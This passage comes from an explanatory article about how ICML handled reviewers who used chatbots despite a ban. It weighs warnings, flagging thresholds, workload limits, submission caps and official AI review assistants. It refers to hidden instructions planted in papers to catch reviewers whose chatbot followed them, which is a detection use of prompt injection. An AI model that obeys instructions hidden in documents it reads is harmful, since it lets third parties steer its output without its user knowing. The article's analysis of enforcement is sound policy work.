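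### What about a warning or a higher threshold?

A warning would have spared everyone, including Erik. In 2025, NeurIPS told area chairs to flag low-quality reviews. Reviewers then had to fix the problems, and the organisers would consider rejecting their papers only if significant problems remained. ICML could likewise have given Erik a few days to write the sixth review himself.

This suits a careless review, because the reviewer can improve it. But Erik had also made a false statement on the review form, and rewriting the review wouldn't undo that. Letting a first offence go unpunished would also tempt reviewers to break the ban. If ICML catches about 17% of people who break it, someone who did so every year would on average get a warning after about six years and a real penalty after almost 12. That assumes the chance of detection is the same each year and ICML keeps records for that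 long.

Warnings would work better during the reviewing period. ICML could have searched each review for the hidden phrases as soon as it arrived and warned the reviewer that day. Erik might then have rewritten his review before anyone relied on it, and the warning might have stopped someone else from using a chatbot on five more papers. The drawback is that warned reviewers would have told their friends about the test, although the method was already public.

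ICML could also have required more than one flagged review before rejecting a paper, for example by reusing its threshold for removing people from the reviewer pool. If no reviewer was the nominee for more than two papers, the published totals give upper limits on how many papers ICML would have rejected under different rules.

| Flagged reviews needed to reject a paper | Reviewers who reached this | Papers rejected |
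|---|---|---|
| At least one (ICML's rule) | 506 | 497 |
| At least two | At most 289 | At most 388 |
| More than half of the person's reviews | 51 | At most 102 |

The highest threshold would have spared at least 395 papers, including Ana's, and still caught most reviewers who copied every review from a chatbot, if the hidden instructions work reliably. If they work 80% of the time, independently for each paper, a reviewer who copies all six reviews has about a 90% chance of at least four matches. If they work only half the time, that chance falls to 34%.

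The drawback of a threshold is that a reviewer who knew the rule could use a chatbot for three of six reviews without risking a paper. ICML could have kept the threshold secret until the following year, or given reviewers below it a smaller penalty, such as a ban on submitting more than one paper. Applying the threshold would have taken almost no extra work, because the organisers had already counted each person's flagged reviews.

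A threshold makes the penalty fit the reviewer's conduct better, but it doesn't help the co-authors of a reviewer who exceeds it. If Erik had copied all six reviews, Ana would have lost her paper even though she had done nothing different. Only an option that separates her paper from his conduct, such as a personal ban or a replacement reviewer, would protect her.

### Could ICML have prevented more breaches?

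Erik used a chatbot because he ran out of time, so a lighter workload might have prevented this. Main-track reviewers at ICML wrote an average of 5.2 reviews each. The conference would have needed about 5,400 more reviewers to bring that down to four.

ACL Rolling Review's *Changes to reviewer volunteering requirement and incentives in May 2025 cycle* (2025) estimated that making every qualified author available to review would result in about four reviews each. Zhong calls this kind of policy a "slow-acting poison", because people who can't refuse will often do the minimum. He has no direct evidence for this, but it is a real risk for a conference that wants less careless LLM use. Having four reviews to write instead of six doesn't make the work easier for someone who never wanted to review.

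The alternative is to accept fewer submissions for review. Since October 2026, ACL Rolling Review has capped submissions at what its reviewers can handle. It guarantees reviews only for papers whose authors provide a qualified reviewer, and the rest enter a lottery. ICLR will let each author submit at most 20 papers to its 2027 conference, only one of which can lack a qualified reviewer among its authors. About 20% of submissions to its previous conference had no such reviewer, which left all the reviewing to other people.

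Zhong doubts that per-author limits would help much, since groups can remove minor contributors' names and submit the same papers. At ICLR 2025, the most prolific author appeared on 42 submissions, but nobody was first author of more than seven. A cap on total submissions would avoid this problem, though using a lottery to choose which papers fit under it would turn away good work by chance, which is hard on newcomers.

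Reviewers who fall behind also need an honest way to be excused. EMNLP's penalty did not apply to anyone who had declared an emergency or reported a delay. If Erik could have returned his sixth paper a few days before the deadline, an area chair could have looked for another reviewer. Too many reviewers might return papers, but Zhong's five-point penalty for skipping a duty would discourage them from doing so casually.

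Some breaches come from confusion rather than overwork. Kim and colleagues found that reviewers often blamed breaches on uncertainty about which uses of LLMs were acceptable. In *Preparing for FAccT 2027* (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026), the organisers of a conference on fairness and accountability in computing promise to define more clearly how reviewers may use AI. Clearer boundaries would help most under a rule like Policy B, since Policy A was already fairly clear.

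Conferences can also supply an LLM themselves. In a 2026 experiment, NeurIPS randomly assigned each participating reviewer's papers to one of three conditions: no assistance, a chatbot with little guidance on how to use it, or a chatbot with more structured guidance. Reviewers and authors had to consent. The chatbot ran inside the reviewing website, which recorded every exchange anonymously. Area chairs were to judge the reviews without knowing which condition they came from. No results are known yet.

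A built-in tool could keep papers away from services that might train on them, and organisers could limit what it does. ACL Rolling Review already offers a restricted tool, described in its *Using the REVAS review assistant tool in the ARR-May cycle* (2026). Reviewers paste in their draft criticisms, and REVAS flags any that are vague or unsupported. It has no access to the paper and doesn't suggest content. In an early trial with 120 reviews, it flagged 209 comments, and the reviews improved after editing, though only by the tool's own measure.

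Kim and colleagues cite better evidence from a randomised study of more than 20,000 reviews at ICLR 2025. About 27% of reviewers who received automated feedback revised their reviews, and evaluators who didn't know which version was which found the revised ones more informative. *AI-Assisted Tools in the CHI 2027 Papers Review Process* (Cox, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes similar plans to pilot AI tools at a leading conference on human-computer interaction.

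But feedback on a draft doesn't help someone who hasn't written one. Erik wanted a finished review, and if the official tool wouldn't write it, he might have gone back to his usual chatbot. Kim and colleagues mention a workplace study in which employees preferred a commercial AI tool to the ones their employer had approved. An official tool also can't satisfy authors who want no LLM involved, so ICML would still have to enforce the ban for them.
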